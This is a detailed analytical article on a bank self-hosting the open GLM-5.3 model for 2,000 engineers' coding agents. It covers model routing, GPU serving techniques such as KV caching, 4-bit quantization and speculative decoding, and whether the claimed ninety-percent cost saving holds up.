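Past tickets are also easier than live work in one way, because somebody has already finished them and so the request usually made sense. A new ticket may be vague or wrong. After the test, the company could randomly assign engineers to each model for a few weeks to see whether the difference holds up on live work.

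### Sending each task to the right model

GLM-5.3 cannot process images, so an engineer who pastes in a screenshot of a broken web page needs another model to look at it. Towards AI's *TAI #210* notes the same limitation in GLM-5.2. According to Cornelißen, a local router at Revolut sends images to a model such as Gemini. In AI Engineer's account, Abitbol reasons that this is better than accepting a weaker coding model just to have one that does everything.

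The router could pass the whole request to Gemini or ask Gemini for a written description that GLM can use. A description is enough if the screenshot shows an error message, but it may leave out a slight misalignment that the engineer wants to fix. Screenshots can also contain customer data, which a bank may not want to send to an outside service. The bank could avoid this by hosting GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai with a plain MIT licence. The Batch describes it as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text.

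Images are easy to route because the software can see that a request contains one. Difficulty is harder to judge, and there are several ways to handle it:

- The engineer can choose. This uses the best available knowledge of the task, but engineers may pick Claude out of habit.
- The router can follow fixed rules, such as sending all work on a critical payments system to the stronger model. Rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they also send trivial edits to that system to the expensive model.
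- A small model can estimate the difficulty from the request, at the risk of misjudging it.
- GLM can try first, with Claude taking over if the attempt fails.

Whether trying GLM first saves money depends on how cheaply its failures can be found. In the example above, if an engineer has to review GLM's attempt before passing failures to Claude, the average cost is $24.90 per accepted task, compared with $22.50 for using Claude from the start. If automated tests catch the failures, the average falls to $17.40, compared with $18.75 for Claude alone. Even that saving assumes that Claude succeeds as often on the tasks GLM failed as on the rest, which is optimistic.

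Switching models in the middle of a task costs extra because one model cannot use another's cache. When a router moves a conversation of 120,000 tokens from GLM to Opus 5.5, Claude has to process all of it at the normal input price, which comes to 48 cents. The same text would cost about two cents if Claude already had it cached. Repeated switching incurs this charge more than once, so it is usually better to choose a model at the start of a task and stay with it.

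Compatible interfaces, like the one that connects Revolut's GLM to OpenCode and Codex, let a company change models without making its engineers change tools. A harness sends requests in a standard format to an address, so a company can often replace the model by changing the address and the model's name. Z.ai's service accepts both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and Z.ai ran many of its benchmarks in Claude Code.

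GLM-5.3 may not work with a harness's existing settings, however. The model always reasons before it answers, and according to Z.ai's documentation, requests to turn reasoning off will fail. A harness that turns it off to speed up small jobs would need new settings to work with Z.ai's service. A company should check such details before it moves 2,000 people to a new model.

Companies disagree about which tasks should stay with frontier models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to spread in repetitive automation. AT&T keeps closed models for writing code, which fits that prediction, while Revolut and Databricks use open models for coding too. Revolut's choice makes sense if most of its coding tasks are routine and easy to check. The cost example suggests keeping Claude for tasks where GLM often fails and engineers take a long time to find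 each failure.

The saving depends on keeping the exceptions rare. If a GLM token costs a tenth as much as a Claude token, sending 10% of tokens to Claude nearly doubles the bill compared with using GLM alone. At 30%, the bill is 3.7 times as high, and Claude accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

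## Running the model fast enough on a fixed number of GPUs

If a self-hosted model keeps engineers waiting, they will want to send more work to Claude, which would reduce the saving. Revolut's main measure of speed is time to first token, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. According to AI Engineer, Abitbol aims to keep this wait below three seconds, because engineers start to complain once it passes five. After that, he considers about 200 tokens per second fast enough.

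Revolut's first set-up was far slower than the target, with a time to first token of 14.26 seconds during the migration. That time later fell 88% to 1.68 seconds, while the same 56 B200 GPUs handled 76% more requests per second. BigGo Finance reports that the bank kept the number of GPUs fixed from April to August 2026. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights only on 25 August, so Revolut probably did most of this tuning on earlier versions of GLM.

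An agent can make its user wait at every step, so the difference adds up. Over a session of 50 calls, waits of 14.26 seconds add up to about 12 minutes, while waits of 1.68 seconds add up to 84 seconds. For this reason, *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, recommends measuring the total session time as well as the wait for each request.

Revolut's new figure compares well with a commercial service. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' use of Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. It estimated that Codex took 3.1 seconds to produce its first token at each step and then generated a median of 61 tokens per second.

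But Revolut gives a single figure for each period, so some long waits may not show. The cloud provider Lambda tested GLM-5.2 on eight B200s in two set-ups, with mean waits of 5.4 and 1.9 seconds. In both, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than nine seconds. The set-up with the shorter mean wait produced 13% fewer tokens per second overall.

Time to first token also excludes most of the time the model spends reasoning before it answers. In a measurement of GLM-5.2 cited by Baseten, which runs models for other companies, the first token of the answer appeared after 7.9 seconds. Processing the input took 0.8 seconds and generating the reasoning took 7.1. An engineer watching the screen will therefore also care how fast the model generates tokens.

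### Prefill and decode

A server handles each request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the input, many tokens at a time. For each token, it calculates data that it will reuse when processing later tokens, and the server stores this data in GPU memory as the KV cache. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it at each step.

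Prefill keeps the GPU's calculating units busy, because the GPU can read a set of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Decode speed depends more on how fast the GPU can read its memory. The roughly 40 billion parameters that GLM-5.3 uses for each token take up about 20 GB at four bits each. NVIDIA gives the combined memory speed of eight B200s as 64 terabytes per second, so reading those weights takes at least 0.3 milliseconds. That would allow about 3,200 tokens per second for a single user, though communication between the GPUs and other overheads keep real speeds far lower.

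Servers process many requests together in a batch so that each read of the model's weights serves more than one user. The GPU produces more tokens in total, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*, a B200 produced more than 4,000 tokens per second when each user received 18. At 50 per user, the best result in SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* was 2,792 tokens per second. Batches are smaller after 5 p.m., when Revolut's GPUs are mostly idle and, according to BigGo Finance, any engineer still working gets 800 tokens per second.

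A request may also have to queue before prefill begins, and queues grow quickly when a server is nearly full. This could explain how Revolut cut the wait by 88% without making its GPUs eight times as fast. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time is proportional to 1 ÷ (capacity − demand). Suppose the servers could handle 100 requests a minute and received 90, a gap of 10, and demand then rose by 76% to 158. To cut the average time by 88%, the gap would have to widen to about 85, which requires a capacity of 243, or about 2.4 times the original.

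### How much memory is left for conversations

The weights take up a fixed amount of GPU memory, and the KV cache has to fit in what remains:

weights in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For the 753 billion parameters on Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, that gives 1,506 GB at 16 bits, 753 GB at eight and 377 GB at four. The real 4-bit file is larger, at about 465 GB, because it keeps some layers at 16 bits, as vLLM's recipe for *GLM-5.3* explains. (vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models.)

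Each B200 has 180 GB of memory, but the server can't use all of it for weights and cache. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), an account of tuning GLM-5.2, the software company DaoCloud allowed 90% to 92%. The table uses 90%. For the cache, it uses the 6.25 GiB (6.7 GB) that Umans' *GLM-5 vs Kimi-K2.5* gives for a 128,000-token conversation with GLM-5, on the assumption that GLM-5.3 needs the same.

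| | Four B200s per copy | Eight B200s per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 648 GB | 1,296 GB |
| Left after 8-bit weights | Does not fit | 543 GB |
| Left after 4-bit weights | 183 GB | 831 GB |
| 128,000-token conversations per copy (4-bit weights) | 27 | 123 |
| 256,000-token conversations per copy (4-bit weights) | 13 | 61 |
| Copies on 56 GPUs | 14 | 7 |
| 256,000-token conversations on 56 GPUs | 182 | 427 |

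Eight GPUs can run one copy of the model, or two copies on four GPUs each. Two copies store the weights twice, which leaves a total of 366 GB for conversations, compared with 831 GB for one copy. This is why Abitbol warns that a model can fit on four GPUs and still run better on eight. If Revolut uses eight GPUs per copy, its 56 GPUs hold seven copies, each shared by about 286 engineers.

Even then, memory is tight. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data involved about 120,000 tokens. At around that length, the seven copies could hold about 860 conversations in memory at once, fewer than one for every two engineers. Many engineers will be in meetings or reading code at any moment, but some will have several agents running.

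### Splitting the model across GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits each layer between several GPUs. Each GPU does part of the calculation, and they exchange results before moving on to the next layer. The model generates each token faster because the GPUs read their shares of the weights at the same time. The exchanges take time, though, so doubling the number of GPUs doesn't double the speed.

A more serious problem with GLM is that it compresses its KV cache into a form that plain tensor parallelism does not divide, so every GPU stores the same copy. When the cloud provider Vultr tested GLM-5 on eight B200s with 8-bit weights, each GPU had 64.49 GiB free for the cache, yet the whole server could hold only 691,392 tokens, enough for five conversations of 128,000 tokens each. One GPU could hold that many by itself with a 16-bit cache, so the other seven were almost certainly storing duplicates.

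To avoid this, a server can assign each conversation's cache to one GPU while still spreading the model's experts over all of them. Each GPU needs its own copy of some of the model's other weights, so the totals in the table are upper limits. The software company Fixstars (2026) used this method, along with other changes, for GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, an older type of GPU. Together, these changes roughly tripled the cache capacity and cut the 90th-percentile time to first token from 59 to 3.8 seconds. This result makes Revolut's improvement believable, and it shows that a slow first attempt doesn't prove a company has too few GPUs.

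Using fewer than eight GPUs per copy of the model is sometimes better. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis got the best 4-bit results from four GPUs, except at the highest speed per user, because short conversations need little cache. For longer contexts, DaoCloud made a choice similar to Abitbol's. It ran its prefill servers in groups of four GPUs to make room for the cache, although it found groups of two about 8% more efficient.

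### Limiting the context window

GLM-5.3 accepts up to a million tokens, but Cornelißen reports that Abitbol says nobody needs that many and 256,000 are enough. A million-token conversation would take about 54 GB of cache, so a copy of the model on eight GPUs would have room for only 15 such conversations.

vLLM assigns cache memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, so a high limit costs little while conversations stay short. The limit matters when a few very long ones crowd out everybody else. In DaoCloud's tests on 24 B300s, a newer GPU with more memory, the servers met their speed targets with about 700 simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens but only 25 of 256,000. Those tests reused no cached text, so real coding sessions would put less strain on the servers.

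When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness has to replace the earlier part with a summary. Details can get lost, and the agent may have to reread files. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such summary in 9.7% of sessions. The share was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code. They link the difference to Codex's smaller context window.

A company can check how long its conversations are before choosing a limit. If 99% stay below 200,000 tokens, a limit of 256,000 will affect very few engineers. It may still affect the hardest jobs, though. Z.ai's scores on long coding benchmarks may also overstate how well the model would perform in Revolut's set-up, because some of them used a million tokens of context.

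### Storing the weights in four bits

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with less precision. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 in eight bits by default. Abitbol prefers FP4, a 4-bit format that B200s can calculate with directly, so it saves time as well as memory.

In SemiAnalysis' comparison, switching GLM-5 from eight bits to four roughly tripled the output per B200 at the same speed per user, partly because each copy needed only four GPUs instead of eight. NVIDIA's *GLM 5.1 NVFP4* (2026), a ready-made 4-bit version of the model, dates from 19 May, about a month after Revolut started hosting GLM. If the bank switched to four bits around then, the change could explain much of its improvement.

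Rounding may make the model worse. A 4-bit GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of the 16-bit model on GSM8K, according to a model card quoted in *Fitting a high-quality REAP-less GLM-5.2 onto 4x DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. GSM8K consists of short school maths problems, so it is a poor guide to a coding session in which one small mistake can cause errors in the next 40 steps. DaoCloud ran more relevant tests on its finished 4-bit system, which scored 85.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real software faults. DaoCloud found its results consistent with those other users had reported for GLM-5.2, but it did not publish a direct comparison with an 8-bit version on the same servers.

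A company can make that comparison itself with the past tickets described in the previous section. Two hundred tickets would reveal a serious loss of quality, such as eight points, but measuring a difference of two points would take about 16 times as many, or 3,200. That is too many for engineers to review, but automated tests could check them.

The server can also store the KV cache in fewer bits. vLLM's recipe uses eight bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory each conversation needs. The figures in the table above are already based on a cache of about that size.

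### Reusing cached text

Caching lowers a company's Claude bill, and it saves GPU time when the company runs the model itself. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214 tokens of output. Without the cache, the server would have processed about 137 times as much input.

Abitbol sets a minimum cache share of 90%, but the server's workload depends on the share that misses the cache. Raising the cache share from 90% to 95% therefore halves the number of tokens the server must process. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) recommends that operators focus on reducing misses for this reason, and especially because the computation needed to reprocess a long conversation rises faster than its length.

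In Zhu and colleagues' data, 95.7% of input came from the cache, but cache misses still caused 3.8 times as much processing as new text did. If the cached share fell to 90%, the server would have to process more than twice as much input.

An average also doesn't show how uneven the waits are. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which uses logs from a working service, finds that most requests reuse either nearly all of their input or almost none. An engineer might therefore see several quick steps and then a slow one, when the server has to reread the whole conversation.

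Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses occurred between the agent's final answer and the user's next message, when the engineer had paused. A company with its own servers can keep caches for as long as it has space, rather than being bound by a provider's five-minute limit. When space runs short, the server will usually delete the caches of engineers' own conversations before those of the material they share. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) describes a simulated coding workload in which common instructions and repository text stayed in fast memory because many sessions used them, while each session's own history could drop out as other sessions took their turns. One remedy is to move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than GPU memory.

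Small changes to the text can also cause cache misses. The server can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of its instructions prevents the server from reusing anything after it. Moving the time to the end of the request solves the problem without any drawback.

With several copies of the model, the router has to send each conversation back to the copy that holds its cache. If Revolut's router chose among seven copies at random, it would pick the right one about one time in seven. Baseten, Fixstars and NVIDIA all use cache-aware routing. The router also has to account for how busy each copy is, because a short wait for the copy with the cache can take longer than reprocessing a small conversation on another copy, but less time than reprocessing a long one.

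### Speeding up decode

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a small component built into GLM to propose the next few tokens. The full model checks them all at once and keeps those before the first mistake. Because decoding spends much of its time reading weights, checking four tokens can take little longer than generating one. The full model still determines every token, so the method shouldn't reduce quality if the software works correctly.

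NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to serving that model for agents, describes a setup that guesses three tokens at a time and advances by an average of 2.69 tokens per check. Generation can therefore run at most 2.69 times as fast as normal, and the time spent making and checking guesses reduces that gain. Guessing more tokens at a time helps only if enough of them are right. It also works better on a quiet server than on a full one, where each wrong guess takes computing time from other requests. Tests on random text tend to understate the benefit because random text is harder to predict than real code.

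A company can also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. On a shared server, a long new prompt slows every answer already in progress, because the GPUs have to work on both. With separate groups, the prefill GPUs process the prompt and send its cache to the decode GPUs over a fast network. In NVIDIA's tests on B200s, with a median input of 64,000 tokens and 90% of the input cached, the results were:

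| | Shared GPUs | Separate GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 64 | 128 |
| Output tokens per second per GPU | 176 | 321 |
| Output tokens per second per user (median) | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| Time to first token (median) | 0.36 s | 1.94 s |

Separation increased output per GPU by 82%, but the wait for the first token became more than five times as long. A company with Revolut's three-second target could accept that. The two tests used different loads, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of separation. The best split of GPUs also depends on the cache share, because prefill needs more GPUs when there are few cache hits. A split that works well in the morning may therefore leave one group idle in the afternoon.

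At NVIDIA's rate of 321 tokens per second per GPU, 56 GPUs would generate about 18,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 276 simultaneous answers at NVIDIA's speed of 65 tokens per second each, or one for every seven engineers. At Abitbol's figure of 200 tokens per second, it is enough for only 90. Revolut's 2,000 engineers don't need 2,000 answers at once, because agents spend part of their time running tests and waiting for people. Even so, Revolut could reach 200 tokens per second for each request at busy times only if fairly few requests ran at once or its set-up were much faster than NVIDIA's.

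Combining these techniques can create new problems. DaoCloud separated prefill from decode and used speculative decoding, but its servers initially took nearly 40 milliseconds per token, twice the target. The software had to process one token for each new request while checking several for the others, and this mixture made it use a slower path. DaoCloud added dummy guesses to the new requests, which cut the time to about 22 milliseconds. Further changes reduced it to 17, or about 59 tokens per second.

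### The order of tuning and the signs of trouble

Abitbol advises companies to tune the GPUs they have before buying more. The order matters because some settings determine how much the others can achieve:

1. Record the real workload, including conversation lengths, pauses, output lengths and the busiest hour. A test with random text and no cache hits can lead to the wrong design.
2. Choose the precision of the weights and the number of GPUs per copy together, since they decide how much memory is left. Check that the GPUs aren't storing duplicate caches, and test the quality of the code.
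3. Set the context limit and the maximum number of simultaneous requests.
4. Raise the cache share by fixing routing, unstable prompts and early deletion.
5. Add speculative decoding, then separate prefill from decode if long prompts still interrupt other people's answers.

DaoCloud put separation first because it had promised a steady writing speed for prompts of very different lengths. Revolut's engineers can tolerate some variation in that speed, so a similar company can reasonably leave separation, the most complicated change, until last. Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

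| What engineers notice | What the operators should check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits at busy times, then normal writing speed | Number of requests in the queue | Too many requests for the GPUs |
| Long waits after breaks or on occasional steps | Cache share for each copy and conversation | Deleted caches or poor routing |
| A normal wait, then slow writing | Share of guesses accepted, and long prompts in the same batch | Failing speculative decoding or interference from prefill |
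| Worse code at every hour | Test results for the 4-bit and 8-bit versions | Quality lost to quantization |
| Garbled or repeated text, mainly at busy times | The same request on a quiet server | A fault in the serving software |

Overloading a server can reduce its total output as well as lengthen the queue. *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports an NVIDIA test of GLM-5.3 on two workstations, in which output peaked at 608 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests. With 32, it fell to 385, and the average request took more than seven minutes. Limiting the number of requests a server accepts at once can therefore get everyone's work done sooner, even though some people have to queue.

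Poor output is harder to diagnose, because quantization and software faults can produce similar errors. Users of GLM-5 reported garbled text, repetition and strange characters in complex coding tasks, according to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, and Z.ai traced these errors to its systems under heavy load. A company that blamed quantization for such errors might switch to higher-precision weights, doubling the memory they need, without fixing the errors. Errors from quantization should persist when load is light, and they may be subtle, such as a few more failed tests or badly formed commands.

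Some faults appear only after days of use. DaoCloud's servers passed short tests, but their system memory use then rose from about 721 to 800 GiB over tens of hours, while every GPU measurement looked normal. The cause was a list in vLLM that grew with each request, and a software update fixed it. A new set-up should therefore run under realistic load for several days before 2,000 engineers depend on it.

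If the queue still grows at busy times after all this, the company probably needs more GPUs. Before it buys them, it can move jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as large batches of automated tests, to the evening. Revolut's GPUs have plenty of spare capacity after 5 p.m.

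## Checking the claim that the bill fell by nine-tenths

In his talk, Abitbol said that GLM's blended cost (total spending divided by all input and output tokens) is about $0.30 per million tokens. He also said that Revolut's invoice is now a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI. BigGo Finance quotes him making both claims in one sentence, as if the second followed from the first, and its own summary calls the 30 cents roughly a tenth of the old cost.

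The bill is the cost per token times the number of tokens, so if the bill and the cost per token both fell tenfold, Revolut must be using the same number of tokens as before. Yet Abitbol says engineers used the agent for far more kinds of work once the budgets ended.

A tenfold fall in the cost per token would also mean that Revolut used to pay $3 per million tokens, which is high. With 90% of its input cached, the 50-call example session used about 3.54 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $4.33, or $1.22 per million. The cached share would have to fall to about 50% for the session to cost $3 per million. The table shows what a tenfold fall in the bill would imply at different old costs.

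| Old cost per million tokens | Change in tokens used, if the bill fell tenfold |
|---|---|
| $1.22 (Opus 4.8, 90% cached) | 59% fewer |
| $3.00 | No change |
| $5.23 (Opus 4.8, no caching) | 74% more |

There are several ways to reconcile the claims:

- Abitbol may have compared the new bill with what today's tokens would cost from Anthropic and OpenAI. Growth in use would then make no difference to the ratio.
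- The old invoice may date from before the budgets, when some engineers were spending 10,000 a month. A few enormous jobs could have used as many tokens as hundreds of engineers use now for small chores.
- Revolut may have counted tokens differently before and after. If it left out cached tokens, the Opus 4.8 session would cost about $11 per million.
- The old invoice may have covered more than coding.
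- Both figures may be rounded. If the cost per token fell to a twelfth and the bill to an eighth, use grew by half.

Revolut's old monthly bill and token count would be enough to check the claim, but as Cornelißen points out, Abitbol did not say how much the bank used to spend.

### Rebuilding the bill from the GPUs

Revolut has not published what it pays for its B200s either, so any reconstruction is an estimate. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, day and night:

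- 56 GPUs cost about $163,500 a month, or $82 per engineer.
- At $0.30 per million, that pays for about 545 billion tokens a month, or 273 million per engineer.
- Each GPU has to process an average of about 3,700 tokens per second.

The rent is the least certain of these numbers, because prices jumped just as Revolut began to run GLM. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported that, on Ornn's index, a B200 cost $2.31 an hour to rent in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April. The price reached $6.11 on 30 May and then fell. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubted it would pass that level again. By 28 November, however, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied rent of $9.52, though possibly on a different measure.

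List prices vary just as much. Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing* gives a median of $6.70 across 20 providers. In *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026), Spheron lists its own price as $10.17 in November and Amazon's as $14.24 in June. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 in November, but that figure covers a group of recent chips that includes the RTX 5090, a much cheaper consumer card.

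Owning the chips costs less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost for a very large cloud company at $1.73 per GPU-hour in July.

| Price per GPU-hour | Monthly cost of 56 GPUs | Per engineer | Average tokens per second per GPU needed for $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.73 (ownership, July) | $70,700 | $35 | 1,600 |
| $2.31 (early March) | $94,400 | $47 | 2,100 |
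| $4.00 (assumed) | $163,500 | $82 | 3,700 |
| $6.11 (30 May) | $249,800 | $125 | 5,700 |
| $9.52 (28 November) | $389,200 | $195 | 8,800 |

At $4, the implied use is quite ordinary. An engineer who uses 273 million tokens a month runs about 77 of the example sessions, or just under four per working day. At Opus 5.5 prices, the cost of that use falls within Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 per developer.

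The claim about the invoice is harder to believe. If the bill fell by nine-tenths to $163,500 a month, it was previously about $1.64 million, or $818 per engineer, which is more than three times the top of Anthropic's average range. The same tokens would cost about $333 per engineer on Opus 4.8 and $218 on Opus 5.5, so self-hosting would save about 75% compared with Opus 4.8 and 62% compared with Opus 5.5. Those percentages don't depend on the assumed rent, because they come from comparing the self-hosted cost of $0.30 per million tokens with Claude's.

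Other reported savings are closer to that range than to 90%. AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, by as much as 56% after it began routing work between models, according to a report quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer. At Revolut, the team behind the financial crime agents found that an open model, Kimi K2.5, cost roughly a third as much as what it replaced, according to Nebius. Neither case matches moving 2,000 engineers to dedicated GPUs, but a saving of 60% to 75% on the same tokens seems more sensible to plan for than 90%. Revolut could still have saved 90% if its old sessions cached badly or its heaviest users were very wasteful.

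### Whether the GPUs could process that many tokens

An average of 3,700 tokens per second per GPU may be achievable, even though NVIDIA measured only 321 output tokens per second, because a blended cost counts cached input in full and the GPU does little work to reuse it. With the mix of tokens in the example session, the 3,700 tokens are about 3,300 cached tokens, 370 tokens of uncached input and 42 of output.

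The closest public test is SemiAnalysis' benchmark, which replays real coding-agent sessions on GLM-5.3, with most of the input cached. On B200s, a million tokens cost $0.065 when each user receives 143 tokens per second. At $1.73 per GPU-hour, that is about 7,400 tokens per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis describes these as output tokens, but the roughly 11 simultaneous users in the test would together receive only about 1,600 per second, so the count must include input. At 195 tokens per second per user, close to the 200 that Abitbol considers enough, throughput falls to about 5,100 tokens per second per GPU.

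Revolut's GPUs could therefore average 3,700 tokens per second if they were reasonably busy day and night. But they are mostly idle after 5 p.m. If all the work fell within 200 hours a month (ten hours a day for 20 days), each GPU would have to process about 13,500 tokens per second, nearly twice SemiAnalysis' rate.

A lower GPU price would solve this. At early March's price of $2.31, the working-hours rate drops to about 7,800, and at $1.73 to about 5,800. The $0.30 figure is therefore easiest to believe if Revolut owns its GPUs or fixed a low rent before the spring rise. At $4, Revolut would probably need slower answers at busy times, a lot of automated work at night or a more efficient set-up than the one SemiAnalysis tested.

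A company that skips the tuning would not get near $0.30 at that rent. imec ran GLM-5.2 on eight B200s without optimising them for its workload and got only about 175 output tokens per second from the whole server. At that speed, the example's mix of tokens would cost about $0.57 per million at $4 per GPU-hour, even if the server were never idle.

### How idle hours change the cost per token

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that people actually use. When the company pays for every hour, the cost per token is inversely proportional to it:

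cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

At SemiAnalysis' rate of 7,400 tokens per second, a fully loaded GPU processes about 26.6 million tokens an hour.

| Price per GPU-hour | 20% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.73 | $0.33 | $0.13 | $0.07 |
| $4.00 | $0.75 | $0.30 | $0.17 |
| $9.52 | $1.79 | $0.72 | $0.40 |

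At $4, Revolut's $0.30 corresponds to 50% utilisation, which is unusually high. According to figures that imec cites, servers for internal developer tools average 15% to 22%, and even well-run ones rarely exceed 25% to 35%. A company that runs its GPUs at full capacity for 200 hours a month and leaves them idle otherwise reaches only 27%.

If Abitbol worked out the $0.30 from the rate at busy times, the true figure at 27% utilisation would be nearly four times as high. If he divided the whole monthly cost by all the tokens, the $0.30 already includes the idle hours. The accounts of the talk do not make clear which he did.

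Automated jobs, such as agents that investigate bug reports overnight, can use the idle hours at almost no extra cost. But they also make cost per token a poor target, because a company could halve that figure without lowering its bill by having agents process useless text all night. Managers should also watch the total bill and the cost per finished task.

### Costs that may be missing from the comparison

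A comparison of invoices can leave out costs recorded elsewhere in the accounts. The table starts with the $4 estimate and an old bill ten times as large. The other amounts are invented: four full-time staff at $90 an hour, one spare server, and 5% of the old bill for the exceptions that still go to Claude, Codex or Gemini.

| Monthly cost | Amount | Running total as a share of the old bill |
|---|---|---|
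| Rent for 56 GPUs | $163,500 | 10% |
| Staff to run the service | $57,600 | 14% |
| A spare server with eight GPUs | $23,400 | 15% |
| Remaining frontier services | $81,800 | 20% |

If Revolut's one-tenth figure covers only the GPUs, these additions would reduce the saving from 90% to 80%. That would still be a large saving, but the company would be paying twice the headline amount. Some of these costs may already be in Revolut's figure. For example, the 56 GPUs may include spare capacity, and a rental contract may cover some of the maintenance.

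Staff costs matter more when the alternative to self-hosting is cheap. They add about 11 cents per million tokens, which raises the cost of self-hosting from $0.30 to $0.41. Z.ai's hosted version of the same model, GLM, costs about $0.42 per million tokens at list prices, assuming the example session's mix of tokens, so staff costs cancel nearly all of the saving from self-hosting it.

### How many engineers a company needs

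A smaller company can work out its break-even point by dividing its fixed monthly costs by what each engineer's usage would cost elsewhere. Suppose each engineer uses 273 million tokens a month, as in the estimate above, and one server with eight B200s can serve 286 engineers, which is Revolut's ratio. At $4 per GPU-hour, a server costs $23,360 a month, and two staff cost another $28,800.

Against Opus 5.5, the company breaks even at ($23,360 + $28,800) ÷ $218, or about 240 engineers. Against hosted GLM, at $114 per engineer, it cannot break even with fewer than four servers, and with four it needs about 1,070 engineers. Shakudo's *AI Model Pricing & Usage* listed GLM-5.2 at the same token prices that Z.ai charges for GLM-5.3, so the result would be similar for either version.

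| Alternative | Monthly cost per engineer | Break-even at $4 per GPU-hour | Break-even at $9.52 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $333 | 157 engineers | 254 engineers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $218 | 240 engineers | About 1,400 engineers |
| GLM from a hosting service | $114 | About 1,070 engineers | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $109 | About 1,120 engineers | Never |

These are the lowest numbers that work, but adding a server can make self-hosting the more expensive option again for a while. For example, this happens when a 287th engineer requires a second server.

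"Never" means that adding engineers doesn't make self-hosting cheaper than buying tokens. Each engineer needs about 20 GPU-hours a month, so once the rent passes about $5.60 per GPU-hour, the GPUs alone cost more than buying the same tokens from a host. At late November's rent, a company that wanted GLM purely to save money would have done better to buy it by the token. A higher hosted price or a server that handled more engineers would change that.

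Companies whose engineers use fewer tokens need more engineers for self-hosting to save money. If engineers use half as many tokens but still need the same number of GPUs at the busiest hour, the token bill halves while the cost of self-hosting stays the same.

imec's test offers a check based on finished work. It gave the same 64 coding tasks to GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, which solved almost the same share, 63.3% and 62.5%.

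| How imec ran the tasks | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, bought by the token | $98 |
| GLM-5.2, bought by the token | $92 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight rented B200s | $71 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight purchased B200s, always busy | $14 |

Hosted GLM saved only 6%, despite its much lower token prices. Renting a server saved 27%, and buying one saved 86%, assuming constant use and excluding power and maintenance. Tuning could improve both results, but the rented server would have to do about seven times as much work per hour to save 90%.

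imec says a B200 server needs to be only 15% busy to beat the token prices, and its closing advice applies that figure to rented servers. Its own figures support 15% only for purchased ones. A server that the company rents around the clock would have to be about 73% busy to match Opus 4.8.

### Renting or buying the GPUs

imec's purchase price works out at about $360,000 for eight B200s, or $2.5 million for 56. Spread over five years, that comes to $1.03 per GPU-hour. The gap between this and SemiAnalysis' $1.73 suggests about $0.70 an hour for power, space and other costs, although a bank would probably pay more than a huge cloud company. On these figures, a purchase pays for itself in about 19 months if the alternative is renting at $4. It takes seven months at $9.52 and more than three years at $2.31.

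Those answers depend on when the company asks. In November 2025, a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the older H200, because supply had flooded the market. By late April the gap was $1.80, according to Tunguz. Buying protects a company from that kind of rise but commits it to today's chips. In Sarı's index, the median rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the oldest group's fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

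Newer hardware can also do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis puts GLM-5.3 at $0.042 per million tokens on a GB200 rack, which links 72 GPUs, compared with $0.065 on B200s at the same speed per user. For the older GLM-5 and 5.1, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a much wider gap, $0.05 against $0.19. A bank that buys B200s may therefore have a high cost per token by comparison in a year or two.

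Hardware that a company owns still costs money while idle. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install a rack of 72 GB300s, an even newer chip, and $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of actual use at 80% to 90% utilisation. At 20%, the cost would be nearly $12 per hour of use, as much as the more expensive cloud services charge.

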